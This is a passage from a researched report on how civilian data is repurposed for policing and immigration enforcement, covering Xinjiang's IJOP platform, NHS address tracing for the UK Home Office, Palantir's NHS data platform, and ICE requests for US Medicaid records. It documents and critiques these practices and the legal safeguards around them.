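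Security use of India's land registers is not documented. Telangana uses them to test welfare claims, and detectives consult individual entries in fraud cases like the one near Visakhapatnam, where land was stolen. Business Standard's 2023 list of NATGRID's planned sources included banks, railways, passports, phone companies and vehicle registrations, but not land registers. The nearest case is Assam's register of citizens, for which residents had to prove their families' long presence in India and could use old land deeds to do so. Residents submitted the deeds themselves, and officials checked them with the issuing offices.

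A police search of land records might also leave no trace, because most Indian states publish them online. Anyone can look up who owns a plot, usually by village and plot number. Finding every plot that one person owns across several districts or states is harder, but an Aadhaar number on each entry would allow it to be done in a single search.

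## Xinjiang's IJOP and the pooling of civilian data

A pooled platform combines data from many databases in one search, profile or alert. India's NATGRID mostly answers queries, so an officer needs a name to start. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang have used since about 2016, compares records on the whole population and sends officers the names of people to investigate, much as ELITE, the Palantir app, gives ICE agents addresses to visit. Some of IJOP's records come from police cameras and checkpoints, and others from electricity meters, fuel stations and officials' visits to people's homes.

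Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim Turkic people. In 2009 rioters in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities. By 2017 the government's "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism had grown into mass detention, in camps that held up to a million people, by credible estimates. In March 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced a government contract for software that would collate data on people's everyday behaviour and predict terrorism.

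### From a fuel pump to a police visit

Suppose a man in Xinjiang borrows his brother's car and stops for petrol. Since July 2016, fuel stations there have had equipment that reads number plates, and drivers must swipe their identity cards before filling up. The IJOP receives this information, detects that the buyer isn't the registered owner, and sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. The official finds out why the man had the car, picks a reason from a drop-down menu, and records whether the man seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.

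Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reconstructs these steps from the app that officials use. Other missions start when a household uses an "unusual" amount of electricity, a phone disconnects from the network, or somebody stays abroad for "too long". The electricity menu lists innocent explanations, such as new appliances, building work or farming, but also tools with no reasonable domestic use. For some missions, the official must also record the person's bank account, relatives, vehicle and internet tools. These answers go back into the platform, so a visit prompted by one odd record adds many new ones.

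The app's code includes instructions for officers at checkpoints when a traveller's identity card, face or phone matches a list. Officers can be told to collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately. One man told Human Rights Watch that an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, a week after police had released him from detention. Officers advised him to stay at home.

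Local officials and police evaluated the people the IJOP flagged before sending some of them to camps for "political education". But they worked under pressure to detain people, and the app scored how well they completed their tasks.

### Police feeds and civilian feeds

Police collected some of the platform's data for security purposes. Cameras, some with face recognition, and checkpoints track people's movements. "Wifi sniffers" collect the identifying addresses of phones and computers. Some checkpoints have "data doors" that also collect these addresses from people walking through, who know only that the equipment is checking their card or face. Police also plug phones into scanners to look for banned content.

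Other data came from services that people used for ordinary reasons, or from officials who presented themselves as helpers.

| Source | Ordinary purpose | Use in the platform | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity meters | Billing | Alerts about "unusual" use, with dates and readings | Alert screen in the app |
| Utility household numbers | Identifying a customer's account | A way to search for people | The app's search function |
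| Fuel stations | Selling fuel | Alerts when the buyer doesn't own the car | Alert screen in the app |
| Parcel firms | Delivery | Details of deliveries | The app's source code |
| Home-visit app | Village aid and "visiting the people" | Information on households | Local government reports |
| Migrant-worker app | Registering workers from elsewhere | Information on workers | Local government reports |
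| Chinese consulates | Visas and replacement documents | Lists of people to investigate | Leaked Party bulletin |

The evidence is strongest for electricity and fuel, because Human Rights Watch could recreate the alerts that officials see. It had no access to the home-visit and migrant-worker apps and relied on local governments' statements that those apps fed data into IJOP.

Home visits were a major source of data. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit villagers regularly, and later required officials to stay in Muslim families' homes. Visiting officials could see things that utility meters can't detect, such as whether a family prayed or owned exercise equipment.

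The platform links these records through the national identity number, which Chinese people need for many public and private services. In the earlier example of K. Lakshmi, software had to guess which of several women it had found. IJOP rarely has that problem, because the fuel station, the phone company and the police all record the same number. Its designers treated the remaining mismatches as grounds for suspicion, so using a phone or car registered to somebody else is enough to prompt a visit.

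### The health checks

"Physicals for All" began in 2016 as a free annual check-up in a relatively poor region. Its stated aims were to improve health services, screen for major diseases and give every resident a digital health record. According to Chinese press reports, some patients were treated for illnesses they hadn't known about, and in some cases the treatment saved their lives.

In February 2017 the regional government authorised a separate programme to register the population. Under its guidelines, as translated in Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017), police and Party officials were to collect photographs, fingerprints and iris scans from everyone aged 12 to 65. Health authorities were to take blood types and DNA samples during the check-ups, then send the county police the blood types and cards of dried blood, from which the police would produce DNA profiles. The age limits did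 not apply to "focus personnel", people the authorities considered a threat, or to their close relatives. Some 18.8 million people had the check-up in 2017, according to the state news agency Xinhua, in a region of about 22 million.

Patients had little chance to learn about the police's role. Official documents on the check-ups list ultrasounds, electrocardiograms and routine blood tests, but not DNA collection. State media stressed that attendance was voluntary, while a local newspaper told officials to work hard to persuade people who didn't want to go. One Uyghur said his neighbourhood committee had demanded that people attend, and that refusing would have looked like a "thought problem", meaning political disloyalty. He never received his results.

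*Police in Xinjiang province gather biometric data under guise of health programme* (Dyer, 2017), a BMJ news item, describes the check-ups as really part of a police operation. The guidelines support a narrower reading, that officials added police collection to an existing health programme. On that reading, it is a clearer case of function creep than a sham clinic would be. But police had invited bids for DNA sequencing machines in September 2016, so they may have wanted the population's DNA almost from the start.

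It is unclear how much of the medical data reached IJOP. Its app has a field for blood type, and officials file the biometric data under the same identity number, so linking the two would be easy. There is no public evidence that DNA profiles triggered the platform's alerts.

### Taking the app apart

Human Rights Watch obtained the app in early 2018, when anyone could still download it, and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the version published on 20 November 2017. This involved disassembling the software to see what data it handled and how. The researchers rebuilt many of the screens and read the source code behind pages that would not load. They then showed the screenshots to a person familiar with the app, who recognised it.

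Human Rights Watch found 36 types of person on whom officials were to collect extra information. These included people who had stopped using a smartphone, people who did not socialise with their neighbours, and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Officials also had to check for 51 suspicious network tools, mainly virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet traffic, and foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Few of the other criteria mention religion or ethnicity. An alert about electricity use would apply to a Han household as well, although the people who ended up in the camps were overwhelmingly Uyghurs and other Muslims.

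Most of the rules seemed to be simple conditions, such as investigating a driver who is not the vehicle's registered owner. The researchers concluded that the platform might be less sophisticated than the authorities had advertised.

This conclusion has limits, because the researchers had no password and did not connect to IJOP's servers. They saw what officials were asked to do, but not how the central system chose its targets, how many people it flagged, whether it used more advanced analysis, or whether it was connected to police systems elsewhere in China. One menu lets an official note that a missing person "has left Xinjiang", which suggests there was no such connection, since a connected system would presumably already have that information.

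Code in an app does not prove that anybody uses it. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app used face recognition from the Chinese company Face++, and BuzzFeed News' *Here's How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims* repeated the claim. The company objected, and Human Rights Watch corrected its report after further checks showed that the Face++ code, in the log-in function, did not work. The researchers know about the parcel records only from source code, so the same caution applies to them.

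The known IJOP alerts need little more than a shared identity number, a constant supply of records and enough staff to visit people at home, so a government could copy IJOP without waiting for better AI. James Mulvenon, an American expert on classified Chinese documents, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) that the platform was a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgment with artificial intelligence. He may be right about the central system, which Human Rights Watch could not examine.

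### Leaks from inside the system

In November 2019, ICIJ published the China Cables, secret documents it had received through a chain of exiled Uyghurs. They include a manual for running the camps and four bulletins about IJOP from June 2017, which the region's top security official, Zhu Hailun, had sent on to local Party and police chiefs.

The Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform sent out the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in four southern prefectures during the week of 19 to 25 June.

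| Outcome for the people flagged | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |

The reported outcomes do not account for about 400 people, and some of the bulletin's local figures do not add up in the English translation. But the local figures for the camps do add up, and by those figures officials locked up about two thirds of the flagged people within days. Only about one detainee in 23 entered the criminal justice system.

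The bulletin also reports problems with the data. Some of those flagged had moved away, some had died and other people were using their documents, and some had phones registered in other names. The bulletin treats these gaps as a further threat and calls people who were hard to check "risks within risks". It describes students and public officials as "difficult to handle". Public officials with no proven problem could clear themselves by writing a guarantee, an option the bulletin does not offer to farmers.

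Two of the other bulletins show how analysts built such lists. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) counts at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed accounts at least three times on one identity card. The count goes back to September 2015, before the first version of the app, so old records became grounds for suspicion under a rule nobody could have known about at the time. The committee's *Bulletin No. 20* (2017) starts with 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones. Analysts compared these users with lists of unauthorised imams, fugitives, people abroad and others, which left 40,557 of them, about one in 46, with "harmful tags". Local officials had to check each of these people and report within three days. Anyone they could not clear of suspicion was to go into "concentrated training".

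Consular files, which held information people had submitted to visit home or replace a lost document, served the same purpose. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and then applied for Chinese visas. ICIJ reports a further list of 4,341 people who had applied for documents at Chinese consulates, with instructions to arrest those under suspicion as soon as they crossed the border.

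The Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet, names more than 2,000 people detained in one part of Aksu prefecture between 2016 and 2018 and gives a short reason for each detention. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes how researchers checked the list. Uyghurs abroad identified 18 of the people named as close relatives. IJOP had flagged one woman on the list for four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The researchers called that number and reached her sister.

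Most of the reasons for detention on the list concern religion, travel, phone use and relatives. Only about a tenth of the entries cite terrorism or extremism, and none of those includes an allegation of violence. Several reasons are ordinary administrative matters, such as having more children than the family planning rules allowed, holding two residency registrations, or not paying rent on farmland. Human Rights Watch describes no reasons involving electricity use, fuel purchases or parcels. The list covers only one area, but it suggests that the authorities sent far more people to camps because of family ties and phone records than because of utility data, even though the utility feeds attract much of the attention.

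An official who had worked with IJOP described to Human Rights Watch a less precise system than the app or the bulletins suggest. Once local governments had quotas, officials arrested people who drank, argued with neighbours or seemed lazy. Later, worn out by the number of missions, they asked leading questions and ticked the boxes that marked people as innocent, so careless checks could also free people. The two-thirds detention rate comes from one week at a harsh stage of the campaign, so it is a poor guide to later years.

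Two later publications cover the camps in more detail than the data. The Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker took from police computers and a group of news organisations published in 2022, contain photographs of shackled detainees and orders to shoot people who tried to escape. The UN human rights office published its own assessment that year, based partly on interviews with 26 former detainees. Two thirds of them described torture or other ill-treatment, and none had seen a lawyer before entering a camp. OHCHR (2022) is strong independent evidence about detention. It also judges the surveillance to be part of a consistent pattern, but its account of IJOP relies on the leaked bulletins and Human Rights Watch's analysis and adds little to them.

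### The Chinese government's position

China's embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ's *About the China Cables investigation*. The embassy said there were no detention camps, only vocational centres set up to prevent terrorism. It said trainees there learned Mandarin, law and job skills and could go home regularly. It added that thousands of terrorist incidents had struck Xinjiang between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years since. At the end of 2019 the regional government announced that all the trainees had "graduated".

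Outside specialists who examined the leaked documents considered them authentic, and former detainees corroborated their contents. Evidence that IJOP exists also comes from procurement notices that name its supplier and from local governments' descriptions of training staff to use the app.

The security argument rests on real attacks that killed many people. If the attacks did stop, the platform could have contributed. But the government also detained people on a huge scale, confiscated passports, built thousands of street-corner police stations and hired a great many officers, so nobody can isolate the effect of the data. The government has not published figures on how many of the people flagged were planning violence. The Zapya search looked for people who spread violent videos, but its criteria also caught people who merely had an unauthorised imam among their contacts.

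### Which changes count as function creep

CETC built the platform for policing, so any initial function creep was in the data fed into it, and the sources of that data differ considerably.

Electricity records and the check-ups fit Koops's definition best. A power company measures consumption to bill its customers. When the police receive the readings, they also use the meter to detect odd behaviour, and customers saw no acknowledgement of the change. Consular applications are similar.

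Fuel stations are a weaker example of function creep. Their identity checks were new in 2016, and selling petrol does not require the buyer's identity number, so they probably collected it for security from the start. Regional counter-terrorism rules also require parcel, phone and internet companies to register customers under their real names. Making private businesses collect data for security is worrying for other reasons, but it involves little change of purpose. The home visits fall in between, because officials presented them as help for villagers while also using them to gather information.

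The platform did later undergo function creep in the opposite direction. Government reports from 2018 and 2019 describe officials using IJOP data to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose model Party members. In Turpan they used it with data from the health checks to pick politically reliable people for "labour transfers", which send Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere under close supervision and often coercion. Human Rights Watch calls this "mission creep", but by the usual distinction it is function creep, because the use of the data changed.

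People in Xinjiang could fairly have objected to all these changes, but doing so could have put them on a list.

### Why the rules did not restrain officials

Chinese law contained rules that should have stopped much of this. Under Article 37 of the constitution, an arrest needs the approval of a prosecutor's office or a court. In general, only criminal investigators may search a phone or take DNA, only for a specific case, and a search requires a warrant. No law forbade WhatsApp or limited stays abroad. The population registration guidelines barred staff from sharing data with outsiders "unless legally authorized".

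Staff who sent blood cards to the police did not break the confidentiality rule in that last clause, because the same guidelines ordered them to send the cards. The rule protected the data from journalists and thieves but left the state free to use them.

The counter-terrorism law also lets police collect and keep biometric and other personal data, and the regional rules define "extremism" so broadly that they cover an "irregular" beard or a refusal to watch television. The UN office therefore sees a legal basis for much of the surveillance, though one too vague to meet international standards. Human Rights Watch thinks most of the practices violate Chinese law. The two views can be reconciled, because broad laws allowed a great deal and officials ignored or evaded the narrower laws that did not, such as those on arrest. They called detention "education and training" rather than arrest, so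 police could order it without a prosecutor. In October 2018, more than a year after the mass detentions began, the regional government amended its rules to provide for the centres.

The limits failed mainly because no independent body could enforce them. The police answer only to the Communist Party, whose regional committee ran the campaign and issued the bulletins. Bulletin No. 14 mentions prosecutors and courts, which should have approved arrests, only as recipients of evidence from the police. People could not find out what IJOP held about them, and the press could not investigate. Some Chinese citizens elsewhere have sued the police for taking their biometric data illegally, but the outcomes are unclear. Officials who objected also risked detention, especially those from minorities.

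Independent courts were slow in the Hesse case, but they allowed a civil-liberties group to sue and win. Without such courts, better wording in Chinese statutes would have achieved little. China's 2021 data protection law may also achieve little, because it leaves enforcement against state bodies to other state bodies.

The constitutional rule on arrests and the warrant requirement both failed.

### What is known since 2020

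The platform may have spread beyond Xinjiang. A procurement document from January 2020 describes an IJOP that CETC built in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about 281 million yuan (43 million dollars). Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, a mostly Chinese-speaking Muslim minority. It is unknown how the police there use the platform.

In September 2025, an Associated Press investigation added evidence on suppliers (Kang, 2025, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*). It drew on a large database and more than 20,000 internal emails from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company and former IBM partner, according to The Tribune's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*. Landasoft copied i2, IBM's software for analysing links between people, and based a predictive policing platform in Xinjiang on the copy. The platform tagged hundreds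 of thousands of people as potential terrorists, according to the AP text in The Denver Gazette. Human Rights Watch had traced IJOP to CETC, so Landasoft may have supplied a component or a parallel system.

IBM said it had ended its relationship with Landasoft in 2014, had banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and had no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's police. As late as 2022, Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold storage and cloud software to police in the two regions and to bodies that supplied police with data. These sales suggest the authorities were still investing in such systems three years after declaring the camps' work finished. Beijing again defended its surveillance as counter-terrorism and dismissed the criticism as hypocrisy, according to Phayul's *US tech giants enabled China's surveillance of Tibetans and Uyghurs*.

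In April 2026 the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) used IJOP as its main case study of what it calls "technogenocide" and described predictive policing as a continuing practice. That is plausible, but the best evidence about the platform still dates from 2016 to 2020. The UN office found that the authorities had shifted towards long prison sentences. This would reduce officials' need to send flagged people to camps but give them no reason to stop flagging people. No known document shows that the authorities have switched IJOP off, or how many missions it sends out now.

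## Promises of confidentiality and UK health data

In Xinjiang, a confidentiality rule bound clinic staff but left the state free to use patients' data. Patients in England have more protection on paper, because the duty of confidence that NHS staff owe them also covers requests from police and immigration officers. Yet for years the NHS gave patients' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, to help it find people suspected of immigration offences. The practice ended in 2018 after MPs threatened to change the law, and a ministerial promise replaced it.

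### A promise and a legal duty

A promise, or policy safeguard, is an assurance from an agency, which the agency or its ministers can withdraw. NHS Digital, which ran England's central patient databases until it merged into NHS England in 2023, promised on its website that patient data were "only ever used for the good of health and care". At the time, it was tracing immigration offenders for the Home Office. Courts sometimes hold a public body to a clear promise, but they usually let it change its policy if it has a good reason and acts fairly.

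The duty of confidence is a law that judges have developed case by case. Someone who receives information in confidence must keep it confidential unless the person consents, a statute overrides the duty, or the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in confidentiality. A minister cannot cancel this duty by announcement, and a patient can sue over a breach. Confidentiality also benefits the public, since everyone is safer if people with tuberculosis are willing to see a doctor.

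The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors and can strike them off, allows them to disclose patient information without consent when withholding it could expose others to death or serious harm, for example when it would help solve a serious crime. NHS guidance from 2010 gives murder, rape, kidnapping and child abuse as examples of serious crime. So a GP could normally give detectives the address of a man wanted for rape, but not of one wanted for shoplifting.

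The public-interest test is weak because whoever holds the data applies it first, and a patient who doesn't know about a request can't challenge the result. An agency can therefore decide in advance how the balance will come out, which turns a legal duty into something close to a policy.

### How the Home Office traced patients

The Office for National Statistics traced people for the immigration authorities until 2008, when a predecessor of NHS Digital took over. Few clinicians knew about the tracing. *Written evidence from NAT (National AIDS Trust) and Doctors of the World*, submitted to Parliament in January 2018, reports that health workers had been assuring migrants that immigration officers could not use their data. A review of NHS data releases revealed the tracing service in June 2014. A month later, the health department still listed as a "myth" the idea that its planned registration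 system would tell the Home Office where illegal migrants were.

The three bodies involved then set out the practice in a memorandum of understanding, which took effect on 1 January 2017, according to the government's *Information requests from the Home Office to NHS Digital* (2017). A director of NHS Digital later told MPs that the memorandum was "not a legally binding document" but a description of a process.

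If a woman who had to report regularly to immigration officers stopped doing so and moved house, the Home Office would first look for her in other databases, typically for more than six months. It would then send a form to NHS Digital's back office in Southport, naming the suspected offence under the Immigration Act 1971 and confirming that it had weighed the public interest. A clerk would check the form and search the NHS register, without having to consult her GP or find out whether she was ill. According to the health-service magazine HSJ, the reply could include her last known address, her date of birth, her GP's contact details and the date she registered.

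In the hearing recorded in the Health Committee's *Memorandum of understanding on data-sharing between NHS Digital and the Home Office* (2018), NHS Digital's chief executive, Sarah Wilkinson, explained that it had applied the public-interest test once, to the whole category of request. Any request that met the criteria passed automatically, and these made up more than 99 per cent of the requests NHS Digital granted to the Home Office. It considered individually only the few requests made out of concern for someone's welfare. The charities knew of no request that NHS Digital had refused on its merits.

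Police faced a stricter rule than immigration officials did. In 2014 NHS Digital's predecessor said that it helped police only with serious crimes such as rape or murder, and usually told them just the region where a suspect had registered with a GP, so a suspected shoplifter had more protection than a suspected overstayer. But the stricter rule was only a policy. CHPI, a health think tank, noted that no memorandum covered requests from the police or the National Crime Agency, and those requests rose by 40 per cent in 2016.

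The Home Office's use of the service grew quickly. NHS Digital's predecessors answered 7,766 requests in the five years to March 2013, and the service approved 12,672 in the next three years. The charities took the figures for the last two of those three years from NHS Digital's review.

| Year | Requests approved | Person traced | Reply updated the Home Office's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 3,087 | 1,987 | 244 (7.9%) |
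| 2015–16 | 6,167 | 4,336 | 195 (3.2%) |

Requests doubled while the number of useful answers fell. EIN, an immigration-law news service, reported that the Home Office made 8,127 requests in the first eleven months of 2016 and traced 5,854 people through them. That period partly overlaps with the table's last row.

### The arguments over sharing

The government's legal case rested on section 261 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which lets NHS Digital disclose information in connection with a criminal offence, even if the offence is not serious. Ministers added that the Home Office received no medical details. They cited a Court of Appeal ruling, in a case about hospital charges, that put such administrative data at the less sensitive end of a spectrum of confidentiality. Migrants could still see a GP free of charge, and some of the offences, such as escaping from detention, were not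 trivial.

Section 261, however, allows NHS Digital to disclose information but does not require it to. The committee's chair, Sarah Wollaston, a Conservative MP and former GP, made this point when NHS Digital's chairman called the power an obligation. The section also leaves the duty of confidence in place, so the government's case depended on how NHS Digital had weighed the public interest.

The benefits were hard to show, because neither Hugh Ind, the head of immigration enforcement, nor the immigration minister could say how many of the 195 updates had led officers to anyone. Ind told the Health Committee that every address was useful, even one that only confirmed what his officers already knew. That is plausible, because matching records make a wasted visit less likely.

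NHS Digital could cite as evidence of public support an Ipsos MORI survey it had commissioned, in which 71 per cent accepted the use of addresses for immigration enforcement. In the same survey, 96 per cent wanted the NHS to keep their address confidential. Many respondents may have been thinking of other people's addresses when they answered the question about immigration enforcement.

The GMC's chief executive wrote that an immigration offence alone did not obviously outweigh the public interest in a confidential service. GPs' professional rules required them to refuse an immigration officer who asked for a patient's address, yet they had to supply the same address to NHS Digital, which would pass it on. The memorandum had five paragraphs on the public interest in immigration enforcement and none on the interest in confidential medicine. A health department official accepted this as "a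 drafting challenge".

Public Health England, the government's own health agency, called the data-sharing "concerning" because fear of immigration enforcement keeps some migrants away from doctors. NHS Digital's chairman, Noel Gordon, dismissed the evidence for this as "bad science". His criticism had some merit, since Public Health England conceded that it had no robust statistics on the effect of this arrangement. But MPs noted that NHS Digital had not asked for equally robust statistics on the benefits to immigration control. NHS Digital had not consulted professional medical ethicists either, according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Memorandum of understanding on data-sharing* (2018), the record of a second hearing that March.

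Ministers also went further than they needed to, arguing in a letter to the committee that people using a taxpayer-funded service could not reasonably expect the NHS to keep non-medical data from other government offices. The same reasoning would apply to benefit fraud or unpaid tax. Wilkinson did not adopt it, and told MPs that any new request would go through its own assessment.

### Why ministers gave way

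In January 2018 the committee asked NHS Digital to suspend the sharing, and the government refused. The committee asked again in a report that April, summarised in WiredGov's *NHS Digital failing to uphold patient interest* (2018), and Wilkinson replied the same day that the sharing was lawful and in the public interest. On 9 May the government suspended the memorandum. Margot James, the minister, told the Commons that the Home Office would stop checking the names of overstayers and illegal entrants against health records, as National Health Executive's *Home Office will no longer use NHS data* reports. NHS Digital (2018) welcomed the change the same day.

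Wollaston and Paul Williams, a Labour MP and GP, had put forward an amendment to the Data Protection Bill. Ministers could have lost the vote, because the government had no majority of its own and was in the middle of the Windrush scandal, over the Home Office's detention and deportation of people who had lived legally in Britain for decades. The evidence on patients' behaviour had not changed in those weeks, and no court had ruled.

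Professional bodies had objected for years without success, but they gave MPs an existing alternative, the rule that only serious crime justifies disclosure. Wilkinson could then present the retreat as bringing the Home Office into line with clinicians' codes.

The effect of the lawsuit is harder to judge. The Migrants' Rights Network, a charity, had challenged the memorandum in the High Court. On legal advice, NHS Digital refused to let the committee publish its public-interest assessment while the case was pending, which suggests its lawyers were worried. The government formally withdrew the memorandum in November 2018, and no judge appears to have decided whether the sharing was lawful.

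Parliament stopped in one afternoon what doctors and regulators could not, and the government's retreat can be read as proof that political safeguards work. But the retreat depended on a weak government, a national scandal and two persistent MPs on the right committee. The practice had also run for at least a decade before that because Parliament didn't know about it.

Officials broke the NHS's own serious-crime rule in these years by handing over thousands of addresses for offences below its threshold. Whether they also breached the legal duty of confidence depends on a balancing exercise that no court reviewed.

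### What tracing remains

The 2018 settlement is itself a promise, because ministers made their concession without amending section 261. Under the new threshold, the Home Office could ask only about foreign offenders with a prison sentence of 12 months or more, according to EIN's *Government announces significant restrictions on data sharing between NHS and Home Office*. Parallel Parliament's *Undocumented Migrants* (2018) records that the immigration minister told Parliament in November 2018 that officials were writing a new memorandum.

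NHS Digital's *National Back Office Tracing Service* page, which NHS England updated in November 2025, lists no such agreement. The Home Office can still ask for non-medical details to protect a person's welfare, and a panel considers each request. Between the suspension and March 2025, NHS England released no details on these grounds.

NHS Digital's *National Back Office* register shows no Home Office traces for January, February, March or May 2026. In those four months police made 34 requests, and NHS England rejected 20 of them because they didn't follow the correct procedure, for example because no officer of sufficient rank had signed. Court orders accounted for another 180 requests. They have become the main route to the register, although, unlike police requests, they bind NHS England.

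The Home Office does not seem to have pressed for immigration traces, so the promise is untested by the strict definition. A later minister could reverse it without a vote, and that would be easier to justify now than in 2018. At that time, opponents could point out that the offences in the memorandum carried two years at most, but in 2022 Parliament raised the maximum sentence for illegal entry to four years.

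Two other changes affect patients' position. The first is the 2025 data Act, which lets organisations treat crime detection as compatible with whatever purpose they originally collected data for. The duty of confidence is a separate rule, so an NHS body must still find a public interest before disclosing a patient's address. The second is the planned abolition of NHS England, which took over from NHS Digital. MPs had criticised NHS Digital for showing too little independence from ministers, though it was legally an arm's-length body. In 2025 the government announced that it would move NHS England's work into the health department, where officials answer to ministers directly.

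The concession did not cover hospitals either. They could still report overseas patients' unpaid bills to the Home Office, which may refuse those patients a visa.

### The serious violence duty

Parliament chose a firmer kind of protection in the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022. The Act requires police, councils, fire services, probation services and the NHS boards that plan local care to work together to prevent serious violence, and gives them a new legal route for sharing information. As first drafted, the bill provided that such disclosures would not breach any duty of confidence. The GMC and the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient data, warned that patients would stop trusting the NHS.

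The government amended the bill in the House of Lords. Under the Act, nobody may use the new route to disclose patient information, and health and social care bodies may not use it to disclose any personal information. Ministers could not remove this exclusion without another Act. The duty took effect in January 2023, and the exclusion is untested because there is no known case of police trying to bypass it.

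The exclusion applies only to this route. A hospital can still tell the police about a particular patient under the older public-interest test, and the GMC advises doctors to alert the police when someone arrives with a gunshot wound or after a knife attack. This advice seems right, since an armed attacker may still be nearby and the doctor can usually make the first report without naming the victim.

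Police and councils can do much of their planning without patients' names, because they mainly need to know where and when people get hurt. The *NHS Digital Data Release Register*, maintained by the privacy group medConfidential, shows that the NHS has supplied the Home Office with hospital data on serious violence since 2022. The NHS classes these data as non-confidential, so they include patients who have opted out of sharing their confidential records.

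### Palantir's NHS platform

In November 2023 NHS England chose a group of companies led by Palantir, the firm behind ICE's address app, to build the Federated Data Platform. This software connects records that hospitals keep in separate systems so that staff can, for example, match patients on a waiting list to free operating theatres. The contract could run for seven years and cost up to £330 million. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, written for the House of Commons Library, that each hospital trust controls the data in its own version of the platform and removes names and NHS numbers before sharing data with the national version.

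NHS England says Palantir may process patient data only on the NHS's instructions and may not use them for its own purposes. Data protection law puts much the same limit on any contractor, so Palantir would break the law as well as its contract if it volunteered patients' records to a police force. No such transfer is known. But the contract would not stop a hospital or NHS England from giving the Home Office a list of patients, and Palantir's software would make the list easier to produce. Patients would have to rely on the duty of confidence, which NHS Digital had found it could satisfy with a single assessment for thousands of people.

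Outsiders have trouble checking whether the limits work. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHS England admitted its paperwork had not disclosed that Palantir staff can see identifiable patient data on the platform. Engineers may well need this access to fix faults, and it is not evidence of misuse. But patients and hospital managers were relying on that paperwork to know who could see the records.

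In 2023 ministers promised Parliament that the platform's national version would leave out GP records, but that promise is now under pressure. The campaign group Foxglove obtained messages in which a senior Palantir executive lobbied a health minister in February 2026 to include them. *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data* (Campbell, 2026) quotes a briefing note that called the case for joining GP and hospital records "unarguable" and advised the minister to "get ahead of and explain" the change. Doctors have good reasons to want the records joined, and the proposal was about health care, not policing. But GP records hold the current addresses that immigration officers wanted before 2018, along with medical histories that they never received. The minister could drop the 2023 promise without asking Parliament, although MPs would surely protest.

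On 16 November 2026 another health minister, James Frith, told MPs that Palantir's contract would continue until 2029 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). Two parliamentary committees had called for it to end earlier. Foxglove complained that ministers could have ended it at the break point in March 2027 (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*). The search for a successor will begin in the second half of 2027, and Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. He emphasised open standards and avoiding dependence on one supplier. These would make it easier for the NHS to change contractors but would not affect who may ask for the data.

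## Legal conditions on disclosure, tested on US health and tax records

A disclosure condition is a statutory requirement that a request for records must meet, such as naming the person sought. It leaves the holder of the records less room for judgement than the duty of confidence left NHS Digital, and a judge can later check whether the request met the condition. Such conditions came under heavy pressure in the US in 2025 and 2026, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, sought addresses from two of the government's largest civilian databases.

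The records come from Medicaid and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. States run Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, but the federal government pays much of the cost and collects records from every state. Undocumented immigrants appear in both sets of records. They can't enrol in federal Medicaid, but it pays hospitals that treat them in an emergency, and some states cover them with state money. They appear in IRS records because they owe income tax like everybody else.

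Health and tax records have opposite default rules on disclosure. Immigration law requires federal agencies to give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, any information in their records about the identity and location of foreigners if it asks. Tax law keeps tax records secret, with listed exceptions.

### Medicaid, from a policy to a court order

Immigrant patients relied mainly on an ICE policy against using health-care data for immigration enforcement, and on similar assurances that federal officials had given patients and states. *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's) reports that ICE rescinded the policy in 2025. That year the health department also began passing Medicaid records to DHS without announcing it, and California and 21 other states sued on 1 July.

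Judge Vince Chhabria issued the first injunction on 12 August 2025, according to Oregon Department of Justice's *Improper Sharing of Medicaid Data with ICE*. It temporarily barred the use of the suing states' data for immigration enforcement, because the government had changed its policy without a "reasoned decisionmaking process". An agency can fix that fault by writing down its reasons, and the departments soon produced new policies. On 29 December Chhabria ruled that sharing basic details was "clearly authorized by law", according to Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules*.

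His December order let the health department share citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID, but only for people "not lawfully residing" in the country. The California Attorney General's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) quotes a further safeguard that barred officials from sharing anything if they could not separate these records from protected ones.

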